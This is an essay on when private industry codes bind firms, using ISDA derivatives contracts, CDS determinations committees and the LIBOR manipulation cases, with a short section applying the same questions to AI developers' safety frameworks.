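# Private codes of conduct in finance and whether AI developers' safety frameworks can bind

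## What could make an industry code bind

An industry code is a set of rules of conduct that firms, or their trade body, write for themselves. Banks and traders have written many, covering standard contracts, the calculation of benchmark interest rates and the treatment of clients. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published codes of their own, known as safety frameworks. No legislature passed these codes, and the firms that drafted them had clear reasons to be lenient with themselves. Yet some very large markets have operated under such rules for decades. When does a rule that firms wrote for themselves change what they do?

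A statute binds everyone within its reach, and the state punishes those who break it, while an ordinary contract binds only the people who agreed to it, each of whom can take the other to court. A code on its own often has neither kind of backing. A firm that publishes its standards has usually promised nothing to anyone in particular, so there may be nobody with a right to sue when it falls short. These categories can overlap. As *Black and white conduct in a world with fifty shades of grey* (Measor, 2017) points out, Britain's Highway Code is not itself law, yet judges give it some effect when they interpret the Road Traffic Act.

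Measor, writing for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, divides the voluntary codes that appeared after the 2008 financial crisis by their purpose. Some settle unclear points of practice, as the Highway Code settles which side of the road to drive on. Others set out general norms, such as acting honestly. One trade body told Measor that large global institutions follow more than 100 such codes and standards, most of them new. Rauterberg and Verstein (2013), in *Assessing Transnational Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market*, call some trade bodies private regulators. Derivatives are contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. They argue that the derivatives market had pervasive regulation, and that the US and UK governments had consciously left the job to the industry. Most accounts of the crisis, by contrast, treat that market as unregulated.

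### Four sources of enforcement

Enforcement means that a firm loses something by breaching a code, and courts are the most familiar way to impose that loss. If firms copy a code's terms into their contracts with one another, a firm injured by a breach can sue for damages. The standard derivatives contract of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) works this way. But a court needs a claimant who knows about the breach and a term that a judge can measure. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the taste of a hamburger as an example of a promise that is hard to litigate. A duty to act with integrity is also harder to litigate than a duty to pay by a certain date.

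A regulator can use its powers to back a code, either by adopting it as a standard or by acting on the findings of the industry's own inspectors. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has twice passed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Measor mentions a milder version for finance, in which central banks refuse to deal with firms that do not follow the relevant code.

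Firms can also expel another firm from a club or a market. The threat works only if membership is valuable and the club is willing to expel. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful test of that willingness. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, after public trust had collapsed, especially following the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. The association made the programme a condition of membership and wrote more than 100 management practices into it. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. A member of its board described the approach as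 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may jointly punish one another.

The remaining mechanism is reputation, where clients hear of a breach and take their business elsewhere. Klein and Leffler modeled when this is enough by itself, without courts. Their assumptions favor reputation, since every customer learns at once when a firm has cheated anybody and none of them trusts it again. Even so, the firm cheats if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it then makes no profit on loyal customers and has nothing to lose when they leave. Reputation disciplines a firm only when the firm expects continuing profits worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

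### The compliance condition

One inequality covers all four. A firm complies when

G < pF + L

where G is the gain from a breach, p the chance of detection, F the penalty if someone detects it, and L the future business that the firm can expect to lose.

The first part comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that an offender compares expected returns. If an offence brings income Y, and conviction has probability p and brings a punishment f, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf, so the offence is profitable whenever Y is larger than pf. Klein and Leffler add L, the expected loss of business from clients leaving. L also depends on detection, since clients leave only if they find out about the breach. If they find out exactly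 when the enforcer does, and the business at stake is worth V, L equals pV.

Suppose a code forbids banks to trade on what they learn from clients' orders, and one bank could make $10 million by doing it anyway. If caught, it would pay a $15 million penalty and lose clients who bring in $1 million of profit a year, which is worth $20 million today at an interest rate of 5%. The total loss would be $35 million. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected loss is $17.5 million, which exceeds the gain, so the bank complies. If the chance falls to one in ten, the expected loss drops to $3.5 million and the breach becomes profitable, even though the rule, the penalty and the clients' reaction haven't changed. The bank breaks even at a detection rate of about 29%, which is $10 million divided by $35 million.

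In principle, a heavier penalty could make up the difference. Becker notes that raising a fine is cheaper than catching more offenders and deters people who are indifferent to risk equally well. In the example, the penalty would have to rise from $15 million to more than $80 million. A government might be able to impose that, but a trade body probably could not, because a member can resign instead of paying. The most the body can threaten is roughly what membership is worth, so private codes depend heavily on detection. This is a problem in markets where only the parties to a trade can see it.

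Better detection does little, though, if no penalty follows. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found no statistically discernible average effect on members' emissions. Raising the chance of detection while the penalty stays near zero would produce this result. Another possible explanation is that the original codes prescribed management practices but let each company choose its own emission targets, so a plant could pass certification while polluting heavily.

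### What a signature can show

Firms often sign public statements that they follow a code, and these signals are supposed to help clients and regulators tell careful firms from careless ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a signal can do that, using education as the example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer cannot tell which is which. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches level 1.5 and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, and does better to take the wage of 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, and so does study. Any required level between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups correctly, even if workers learn nothing from their education.

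The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A code can work like Spence's education requirement when careful firms already have the controls it demands and careless firms would have to build them. But if nobody checks, a careless firm can sign the code without building the controls.

Something like this seems to have happened in the chemical industry. King and Lenox compared each firm's toxic emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business, and found that firms dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They describe a "smoke screen" in which shared membership makes it harder for outsiders to pick out the bad performers. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly,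 although that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier relative to other firms than they were.

Signing a code can reveal something about a firm's intentions even if signing is free, provided that breaking the code later would be expensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in 2023. It uses the term "tying hands" for public promises that would be embarrassing to break, including commitments to test AI models. It distinguishes these promises from costs that a company sinks at the start (building test facilities), pays in instalments (continuing verification) or can later earn back (research into more interpretable models). The compliance condition applies again to hand-tying promises. A firm that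 means to keep its word expects to pay nothing, while a firm that means to break it expects to pay pF + L. If that sum is close to zero, both firms will sign, and their signatures won't distinguish them.

### Coordination and collective action

Some codes can bind without punishment. For example, two banks might be choosing between an old contract form and a better new one. In each cell, the first number is Bank A's payoff and the second is Bank B's.

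| | B uses the old form | B uses the new form |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the old form** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the new form** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. Each bank wants to do what the other does, so once both use the new form, neither gains by leaving it, just as no driver gains by switching sides when everyone drives on the left. The banks may need only a published text and a common starting date, and no one has to police the result. But while both use the old form, a bank that switches alone sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0, so both may keep the old form for years even though they agree that the new one is better.

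Now take two firms that would both gain if both held back from some profitable but harmful practice.

| | B holds back | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each firm does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. This is a collective action problem, because both firms end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Signing a code doesn't change these payoffs unless firms expect a penalty for breaking it. If the expected penalty is greater than 1, each firm does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

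A shared reputation tends to create the situation in the second table. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales. Chemical companies faced this problem after Bhopal because the public mostly did not distinguish between them. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, finds that codes appear in industries that citizens and government already distrust, and that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of an association without joining it. But a company as large as Du Pont depends so much on the industry's reputation that it may gain from holding back even if smaller firms free ride.

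Real codes often mix the two problems, and even pure coordination has winners and losers. Measor remarks that a manufacturer of right-hand-drive cars would have a vested interest in the rule that people drive on the left.

### How insiders can exploit a successful code

In *The Limits of Private Ordering within Modern Financial Markets* (2014), the legal scholar Dan Awrey develops that suspicion into a general account of private ordering, meaning rules and institutions that market participants make for themselves. He begins with the case in favour. Firms invest in standard contracts, exchanges and benchmarks because they expect to keep much of the benefit. Shared rules make trading cheaper, which draws in more traders. More trades reveal more about prices, and better information makes trading cheaper still. If rival rules worked better, one would expect the market to move to them.

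Awrey gives three reasons why it may not. The first is network effects. A contract form or benchmark is worth more to each user the more others use it, so newcomers choose it for its popularity even if it is poor. The second is path dependency. A firm may rationally keep a worse arrangement if switching would cost more than the improvement is worth. The third is unequal power. The core firms in finance are dealers, the large banks that quote prices and trade with clients and one another. They help write the rules and also provide liquidity, the ready supply of trades that everyone else needs. A client who dislikes the dealers' contract or benchmark cannot easily reject it and still get the liquidity.

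Awrey cites suggestive evidence of lock-in from a study by Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati of government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003. Many of these bonds required every holder to agree before a struggling country could change the payment terms, so a single holdout could block the change. After debt restructurings in 2000 drew attention to the problem, issuers moved towards majority voting, but slowly and unevenly. The slow shift may overstate the inertia, because a government can also use a unanimity clause to show that it does not expect to need to restructure its debt.

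Awrey compares the danger to letting a referee bet on the match. This might be tolerable if teams could hire another referee or catch the cheat. It becomes serious when there are few qualified referees, all of them use the same contract, the contract permits betting, and nobody can find out who bet. Awrey sees that arrangement in LIBOR, the interest rate benchmark that banks calculated from their own reports while holding contracts that depended on it. In the compliance condition, secrecy lowers p and a client's lack of alternatives lowers V, and clients have fewer alternatives as a code becomes more successful. Rauterberg and Verstein accept that private regulation carries this risk, but they worry that more government intervention would fragment rules that now work across borders. Both points can hold, because a common text may be worth keeping even when the firms that use it should not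 judge disputes about it.

### AI safety frameworks and five questions

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its core is usually an if-then commitment to put stated safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example in 2023. Typically the developer writes the policy, runs or arranges the tests, interprets the results and decides when to revise the text, so its position is close to that of Awrey's referee. Outsiders see much of this only if the developer shows them. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that AI companies' voluntary promises to share information with the US government will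 be insufficient as companies have more to lose by being open.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King looked back on research in the field and concluded that effective programmes draw on outside pressure from campaigners or governments, have impartial checks, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Combined with the theory of signals and payoffs, his conclusions suggest five questions to ask of any code for banks or AI developers.

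1. Who can detect a breach? A client who sees only its own trades is in a much weaker position than an auditor with access to everyone's records.
2. Who can punish it? The punisher needs a reason to act as well as the power, and a trade body that lives on its members' fees may be short of both.
3. What does signing cost, and does it cost a careless firm more than a careful one?
4. How does each new signatory change the next firm's incentive? With a shared contract form, every firm that joins makes joining more attractive. With a promise to hold back, the others' restraint may simply leave more to gain by breaking ranks.
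5. Who can rewrite the text? A bank cannot normally change a signed contract without the other side's consent. A developer that can amend its own commitment shortly before it would start to hurt has promised a good deal less.

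## Derivatives contracts, 1985 to 2009

ISDA's standard derivatives contract does well on most of these questions, which helps explain why firms still use it after almost forty years. It began as a way to cut the paperwork on swaps.

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments over a set period. Typically one pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a floating rate that follows the market. They calculate both payments on a notional amount, which never changes hands. If the notional amount is $100 million, the fixed rate is 6.5% and the floating rate is 7%, the party paying the floating rate owes a net $500,000 for the year.

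Awrey traces swaps back to the currency controls that followed the Second World War. A company that could not send money to its foreign subsidiary would look for a foreign company with the opposite problem, and each would lend to the other's subsidiary in its own country. Banks found the partners and often acted as the counterparty to both, so that neither company had to rely on a stranger's credit. After governments lifted the controls in the 1970s, companies continued to exchange payments without making the loans.

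The bank in the middle became the swap dealer. In theory a dealer finds clients on both sides and earns a fee without betting on interest rates, but this works only if the two contracts mirror each other. If one client's contract excuses that client from paying in some event, while the other client's contract still obliges the dealer to pay, the dealer makes a loss that wasn't caused by a change in interest rates.

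In the early 1980s banks negotiated most swaps from scratch, so mismatches of this kind were hard to avoid. Swap dealers founded ISDA in 1985 and published a glossary of standard terms the same year. The first full standard contracts, known as master agreements, followed in 1987. Each dealer wanted to use the same wording as the others, so agreeing on a standard was close to a pure coordination problem.

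The contract spread widely. At the end of 2011, about 138,000 collateral agreements were in place for privately negotiated derivatives, and Rauterberg and Verstein report that 85% of them were ISDA's. ISDA had only about seventy staff in 2008. The notional value of these derivatives rose from $3.45 trillion in 1990 to roughly $710 trillion in 2013, although notional amounts greatly overstate the money at risk.

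### One agreement for every trade

Two firms sign the Master Agreement once, normally before their first trade. The printed text is the same for everyone, and an attached schedule records the two firms' own choices, such as whether English or New York law applies. After that, each trade needs only a short confirmation with its amounts, dates and rates. A clause in the agreement makes it and all the confirmations a single contract.

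That clause matters when one of the firms fails. The agreement lists events of default, which include failing to make up a missed payment within a short grace period, defaulting on other large debts, and becoming insolvent. If one of these occurs, the other firm can begin a process called close-out netting. It sends a notice that ends all the trades on the same date, values each trade, broadly at the cost of replacing it, and combines the gains, losses and unpaid sums into one figure that one firm owes the other.

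Suppose A owes B 100 on some trades, B owes A 80 on others, and A goes bankrupt. With netting, B has a claim for 20, so its exposure to A falls from 100 to 20. Without netting, A's liquidator could collect the full 80 from B, while B would have to claim its 100 alongside the other creditors. If creditors receive 30% of what A owes them, B loses 14 with netting and 70 without it.

| | Without netting | With netting |
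|---|---|---|
| B pays to A's estate | 80 | 0 |
| B's claim on the estate | 100 | 20 |
| B collects on its claim | 30 | 6 |
| **B's net result** | **−50** | **+6** |

Netting leaves B better off by 56. If the payout rate stays at 30%, that 56 is money A's estate would otherwise have had for its other creditors.

### Why the terms bind

ISDA doesn't have to detect or punish breaches of the Master Agreement, because the other party to the contract can detect them and sue. That party knows almost at once when a payment has not arrived, the contract fixes the amount, and a bank can afford lawyers. In the compliance condition, p is close to one and F is the sum due plus interest and costs.

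Courts have generally enforced the contract as written, but they have differed over a clause that lets a firm stop paying a counterparty that is in default. In 2009 a New York bankruptcy court ruled that the technology company Metavante could not keep withholding payments from the bankrupt Lehman Brothers. The English Court of Appeal took a broader view of the clause in *Lomas v JFB Firth Rixson* in 2012, upholding it even where the suspension could last indefinitely.

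Insolvency was a harder problem, because A's other creditors never signed the agreement between A and B. Bankruptcy laws often freeze a failed firm's contracts, and may let a liquidator keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest. A and B cannot reliably override such a law by contract. ISDA therefore drafted a Model Netting Act, urged legislatures to adopt it, and commissioned legal opinions country by country. By November 2014, at least forty jurisdictions had netting legislation based on ISDA's guidance, according to Awrey.

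The most successful private code in finance relied on public law for its central protection, special treatment in bankruptcy. Awrey cites legal scholars, including Mark Roe, who argue that this treatment creates moral hazard, because a firm that expects to be paid ahead of other creditors has less reason to check whether its counterparty is sound.

### Changing thousands of contracts at once

A standard contract is hard to change once firms have signed it, because each pair of firms has its own agreement. If 100 firms all trade with one another, amending their agreements one by one would take 4,950 negotiations.

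An ISDA protocol lets 100 firms amend their contracts with one another by signing 100 letters, instead of negotiating a separate amendment for each pair of firms. ISDA publishes the text of the amendment and lists the firms that have accepted it by sending in a signed adherence letter. The amendment then applies to existing contracts between any two listed firms, as if they had negotiated it themselves. Contracts with a firm that hasn't signed stay as they were.

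Signing therefore changes a firm's legal obligations immediately, which a statement of support for a code usually does not. Signing also becomes more useful as others join, since the first letter has no effect alone but the hundredth can amend 99 agreements. A protocol can't force a holdout to sign, though, which mattered when regulators later wanted the whole market to accept terms that some firms disliked.

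### The backlog of 2005

Standard terms are of limited use if the parties have no signed record of what they traded. By 2005 this had become a serious problem in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower gets into financial trouble. Dealers agreed trades in moments but often confirmed them on paper, and investors sometimes passed their side of a trade to another firm without telling the original dealer. *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes backlogs of thousands of trades that dealers had not formally confirmed. If a borrower had defaulted, some parties could have disputed who owed money to whom.

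Everyone in the market knew that credit derivatives were being processed sloppily. Wood reports in *Crackdown on credit derivatives processing* that regulators had already been prodding the dealers, with some results but not enough to satisfy the Federal Reserve. In September 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in fourteen major dealers and pressed them to commit to targets. That month, ISDA launched a protocol under which firms had to get consent before transferring a trade. A year later, the New York Fed reported that the fourteen dealers had cut their unconfirmed trades by 70%, and those more than 30 days old by 85%.

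Each dealer had a reason to wait, because automating confirmations costs money and works only if the other side automates too. The dealers might still have cleared the backlog eventually, since they bore the risk, but the targets gave them a common date. ISDA already had a way to distribute technical rules, so the New York Fed did not need to write them itself.

### Credit default swaps and the Big Bang

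The most common credit derivative is the credit default swap (CDS). A buyer pays a regular fee to a seller, who compensates the buyer if a named company or government suffers a credit event, such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain kinds of debt restructuring. The buyer does not have to own any of the borrower's debt. The notional value of CDS contracts grew from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to more than $57 trillion in mid-2008.

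At first, CDS buyers usually had to hand over bonds to collect their money. If a bond with a face value of $10 million was worth $3 million after the default, the buyer delivered it and received $10 million. But many buyers held no bonds. Before the car-parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, the CDS contracts on it totaled nearly 13 times its debt. When many buyers rush to get the same bonds, they push up the price, which reduces what their protection is worth.

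The parties also had to agree that a credit event had happened. Under ISDA's earlier terms, the dealer that had arranged the trade usually decided first, and a client who objected could appeal to a third party, typically another dealer. Two disputes over the same company could end differently. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters, explains that one dispute could spread because firms often bought protection from one party and sold it to another, expecting to pass the same bonds down the chain. If one firm refused to settle, those further along were stuck as well.

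ISDA had been running auctions to set a single price for a defaulted company's bonds, and each auction needed its own protocol. The first to cover contracts on a single company was for Dura, a car-parts maker, in 2006. On 8 April 2009, the Big Bang Protocol made auctions a standard term of credit default swaps and created determinations committees to decide whether a credit event had occurred. The protocol changed existing contracts, and a supplement published with it covered new ones.

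Five committees each cover one region. Each was designed to have fifteen voting members, ten dealers and five investment firms. Anyone with a relevant trade could submit a question. The committee's answer bound the parties to every trade on the standard terms unless they had agreed otherwise.

A ruling on whether a credit event has occurred needs 80% of the committee's votes, or twelve of fifteen. If no answer gets twelve votes, the question goes to three outside experts, whose power depends on how the committee split.

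| Support for the leading answer | Votes out of 15 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 12 or more | The answer is binding |
| Over 60% but under 80% | 10 or 11 | The answer stands unless all three experts prefer another |
| 60% or less | 9 or fewer | Two of the three experts can choose another |

The ten dealers have two thirds of the votes, so they cannot reach 80% by themselves. But if they vote together, only a unanimous panel can overrule them.

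After a credit event, the committee can call an auction and list the debts that it will cover. Dealers first quote prices at which they would buy and sell that debt, which produces a provisional price. Firms that want to deliver or receive actual bonds submit requests, and the organisers work out whether there are more bonds to sell or to buy. Dealers and investors then bid for the surplus, and the price that clears it applies to all the contracts. If that price is 70 cents on the dollar, the seller of $10 million of protection pays $3 million. A study by Mikhail Chernov and colleagues found that auctions undervalued the bonds by 6% on average, which would mean that sellers of protection pay a little too much. Still, every buyer of protection gets the same price, and nobody has to find bonds to deliver.

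The best-known ruling came in March 2012, after Greece wrote majority-voting clauses into its existing bonds and used them to push through a restructuring. Many governments were watching when the fifteen financial firms on the European committee decided that this was a credit event. The process is usually fast by legal standards. In the five years before ISDA's review, the committees answered about 57% of 142 questions within 30 days.

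### Dealers as judges

Awrey objects that committee members rule on contracts from which they may gain or lose. Suppose a dealer has sold a net $1 billion of protection on a company whose bonds now fetch 40 cents on the dollar. The dealer owes $600 million if the committee finds a credit event, and nothing if it does not. The worry is that dealers will vote for the outcome that favors their own positions ("vote their book") or trade votes with one another across several cases.

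Awrey found little in the 2014 rules to stop committee members from voting to benefit their own trades. Members did not have to separate their committee representatives from their traders, and nobody monitored compliance. The rules excluded liability except for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. ISDA drew much of its income and standing from the dealers it would have had to discipline, and outsiders could not see which decisions would profit a dealer. This kept both the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F) low. Awrey compares the arrangement with LIBOR, which many of the same banks had manipulated.

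Awrey concedes that the charge lacks direct evidence, because the positions needed to test it are private. Dealers are also supposed to balance their trades, and if they do, a ruling would cost them about as much on one side as it earned on the other. A dealer that distorts the meaning of a term today may have the precedent applied against it when its position is reversed. Adding investment firms would not remove the conflict, because ISDA's review judged them more likely than dealers to hold unbalanced positions.

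In January 2016 new rules required members to keep written policies on conflicts of interest and to choose decision-makers who were sufficiently independent of the trading business, such as lawyers. But those people could still know their firm's position and discuss a case with traders who wanted a particular answer, and a member with an unmanageable conflict had no right to step aside. One regulator reminded Linklaters that the LIBOR banks also had conflict policies. Some firms went beyond the rules and kept their representatives from knowing the firm's net position, but outsiders could not tell which firms did this.

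Defenders of the committees point out that most rulings are unanimous. This is less reassuring because people Linklaters interviewed described a reluctance to vote with the minority, after market participants had accused earlier dissenters of acting from self-interest. By April 2024 only four questions had gone to the outside experts. Simon Firth, who led the review, offered a more practical explanation in IFR's *Lawyers welcome CDS panel proposals*, saying that members must hold a full debate and vote before they can refer a case. Linklaters found broad agreement that the committees generally reach the right result, but nine of the organisations it consulted were committee members, and ISDA had asked it not to review the substance of any decision.

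Some of the disputed cases were hard to decide. GlobalCapital's *Changes for ISDA in testing week for CDS* reported that a question about the Portuguese lender Novo Banco had gone to the outside experts just as ISDA was overhauling the committees' rules. In August 2017 the Asian committee dismissed a question about Noble Group, a commodities trader, without ruling either way. Some parties then tried to settle their contracts privately, the kind of confusion the committees existed to prevent. In May 2023 somebody asked whether Credit Suisse had become bankrupt and attached more than a thousand pages, but did not identify the facts that supported the claim.

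### Reforms up to 2026

The committees were also running short of members. By 2024 most had nine dealers and three investment firms instead of ten and five. Linklaters recommended adding up to three independent members, perhaps retired judges, and letting a simple majority refer hard questions to an independent panel. In a wider consultation, ISDA (2024) found broad support for independent members and for a separate body to oversee the committees. Firth told ISDA's annual meeting that regulators would like to go further and have a completely independent committee, according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025).

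The first change came in July 2025, when the committees voted to hand rule-writing to a new governance committee, as ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) describes. The new body is not independent of the market. Those attending its April 2026 meeting represented nine banks, five investment firms and five companies that provide clearing, data or other services (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2026). But it does separate rule-making from judging. Under the plan in ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025), a rule change would need an 80% vote and could not affect a live credit event.

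A later draft would loosen that last restriction. Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would let a determinations committee amend certain rules for a case it was already considering, by an 80% vote and normally after seven days of public comment. These include procedural rules, but also rules on matters whose resolution would be "in the general interest of the market", which could cover a great deal. Members with money at stake could change the rules during a case. The draft would also have committees publish the main reasons for their rulings, but dissenting views would appear only if the voting members agreed unanimously. The governance committee invited comments on the proposals until the end of May 2026.

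In June 2026, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would administer the committees, and its general counsel spoke of moving towards decision-makers who do not trade in the market. In July, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) ordered work on rules for using confidential loan documents as evidence. These changes took outside criticism, pressure from regulators and a shortage of volunteers. ISDA now accepts much of Awrey's point, but seventeen years after the Big Bang, firms that trade CDS still decide whether CDS pay out.

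### What the contracts left alone

None of these rules limited how much protection a firm could sell. AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, had a subsidiary that sold CDS protection on about $80 billion of complex securities, many of them backed by American mortgages. The contracts required it to post collateral if the securities lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened in 2008, and AIG could not raise the cash. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

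The contracts were working largely as written. Buyers had a right to collateral and demanded it, which protected each of them but drained AIG's cash faster. Netting helped little because it cancels debts that run in opposite directions, and AIG had overwhelmingly sold protection on these securities rather than bought it. Standard terms may have added to the danger by making large positions quicker and cheaper to build.

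ISDA's documents had dealt with the risk that two firms would disagree about what they owed each other. Limiting a seller's total exposure would have been a collective action problem, since any dealer that refused to trade with a heavily exposed seller would have lost business to the others. Each buyer could also see only its own trades with AIG. Public supervisors were not much better placed, because no single regulator had authority over all the firms in the CDS market, as GAO told Congress in 2009.

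## LIBOR under the banks' own rules, 1986 to 2014

Most interest rate swaps in dollars and sterling took their floating rate from LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, a daily estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another without security. As Awrey objected, the banks that supplied the estimates also traded contracts whose value depended on the rate.

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade body for banks operating in London, began publishing LIBOR in 1986, originally for dollars, sterling and yen. By 2012 it covered ten currencies and fifteen borrowing periods from overnight to one year, or 150 rates every working day. Banks used it for much more than swaps. A company might pay two percentage points over six-month LIBOR on a loan, and many mortgages worked the same way. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of contracts that used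 LIBOR at $300 trillion or more, although most of that was the notional value of derivatives.

### How the banks calculated LIBOR

The BBA chose a panel of banks for each currency, with sixteen banks on the dollar panel. Just after 11 a.m. in London, each bank submitted the rate at which it could get a loan of reasonable size if it asked other banks for offers and accepted one. The BBA's agent, Thomson Reuters, ranked the submissions, dropped the highest and lowest quarters, and averaged the rest.

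A submission was normally an opinion. The UK Supreme Court judge Leggatt (2025), in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, explains that on most mornings a bank had not received an offer for the loan in question. The submitter had to estimate the rate from recent borrowing, prices in related markets and what brokers were saying. Several figures could be reasonable on the same day, and the submissions were averaged partly to smooth out these differences.

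Suppose that the sixteen banks submit these rates, in per cent:

- lowest four, dropped: 2.46, 2.47, 2.48, 2.48
- middle eight, counted: 2.49, 2.49, 2.50, 2.50, 2.50, 2.50, 2.51, 2.51
- highest four, dropped: 2.52, 2.52, 2.53, 2.55

The middle eight add up to 20.00, so LIBOR is 2.50%. Now suppose one of the banks at 2.50% receives the floating rate on $10 billion of swaps that reset every quarter. If it submits 2.51% instead, which is one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) higher, the average rises by an eighth of a basis point. On $10 billion, that is $125,000 a year, or $31,250 for the quarter.

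| What changes | LIBOR | Gain on $10 billion for one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.50000% | – |
| One bank moves from 2.50% to 2.51% | 2.50125% | $31,250 |
| One bank moves from 2.50% to 2.60% | 2.50250% | $62,500 |
| Two banks move from 2.50% to 2.60% | 2.50500% | $125,000 |

Dropping the highest and lowest submissions gave only partial protection. A submission of 2.60% is dropped, but it takes one of the four places at the top and so pushes a submission of 2.52%, which would otherwise have been dropped, into the average. The method did limit the damage that one bank could do, since in this example a submission of 26% would have had the same effect as 2.60%. The limit was weaker if banks worked together.

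A case from November 2005 shows how small the movements could be. A supervisor of derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York told the bank's London submitter that the traders would prefer a higher one-month rate, because they were due to receive payments on about $15 billion. The submitter had planned to enter 4.29% but entered 4.295%. The other seven banks counted in the average all submitted 4.29%, and LIBOR came out at 4.29063%. The increase would have been worth a little under $8,000 to Deutsche Bank for the month, at its counterparties' expense.

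### Traders seeking profit

Gains of that size add up if requests are frequent, as they were at Barclays. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, reviewed years of the bank's messages. Its *Final Notice* (2012) counts at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009, and fewer for yen LIBOR and Euribor, the euro equivalent. In February 2006, dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days on which Barclays submitted a rate. At least fourteen traders, some of them senior, took part over the years. One would shout across the trading floor to check that no colleague needed the rate to go the other way, and another set calendar reminders to make requests.

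On Friday 10 March 2006, two traders asked Barclays' submitter for a low three-month rate the following Monday. One wrote that the desk had about 80 billion resetting that day and hoped Barclays would submit a rate low enough to be "kicked out" of the average. On Monday the submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. If Barclays' figure was one of the eight that counted, and the 80 billion was in dollars, the change was worth about $250,000.

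The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with Barclays' subsequent submissions. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were not, and the rest were unclear. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, since a request for a lower figure will sometimes coincide with a falling market. The FSA partly allowed for this by checking whether Barclays had also moved relative to the other banks. The messages in which submitters named the figure they would otherwise have chosen are much harder to attribute to coincidence.

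One submitter admitted to investigators that he had shifted his figures by a basis point or two to help the traders, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he submitted. Years later, the criminal cases depended on whether such a submission was false.

Barclays traders also sent at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about Euribor, and passed on requests from those traders. One outside trader, who had feared heavy losses if the rate stayed unchanged, offered to open a bottle of Bollinger in thanks. The averaging method worked best if the banks, which were supposed to be competitors, formed their views separately.

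### Banks hiding weakness

During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason unrelated to swaps to understate their borrowing costs. The BBA published each bank's submission every day alongside the average. A high submission implied that others would lend to the bank only at a high rate, which suggested that it might be in trouble. Submitting a low figure to avoid this impression became known as lowballing.

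Barclays' submissions were higher than those of other banks when the crisis began, and journalists asked whether it was short of cash. Barclays believed that the other banks' figures were unrealistically low. Its senior managers worried about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to lower the rates. The FSA found that this happened on numerous occasions between September 2007 and May 2009, but it could not establish where the instructions had started. CFTC (2012), the US derivatives regulator's announcement of a parallel settlement, attributes the false reports to instructions from members of senior management.

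Lowballing was a collective action problem. If all sixteen banks had reported honestly, the whole panel would have looked weak, but no single bank would have stood out. Once some banks understated their rates, an honest bank looked like the one that was failing. Barclays lowered its submissions, and they were still high relative to the other banks'.

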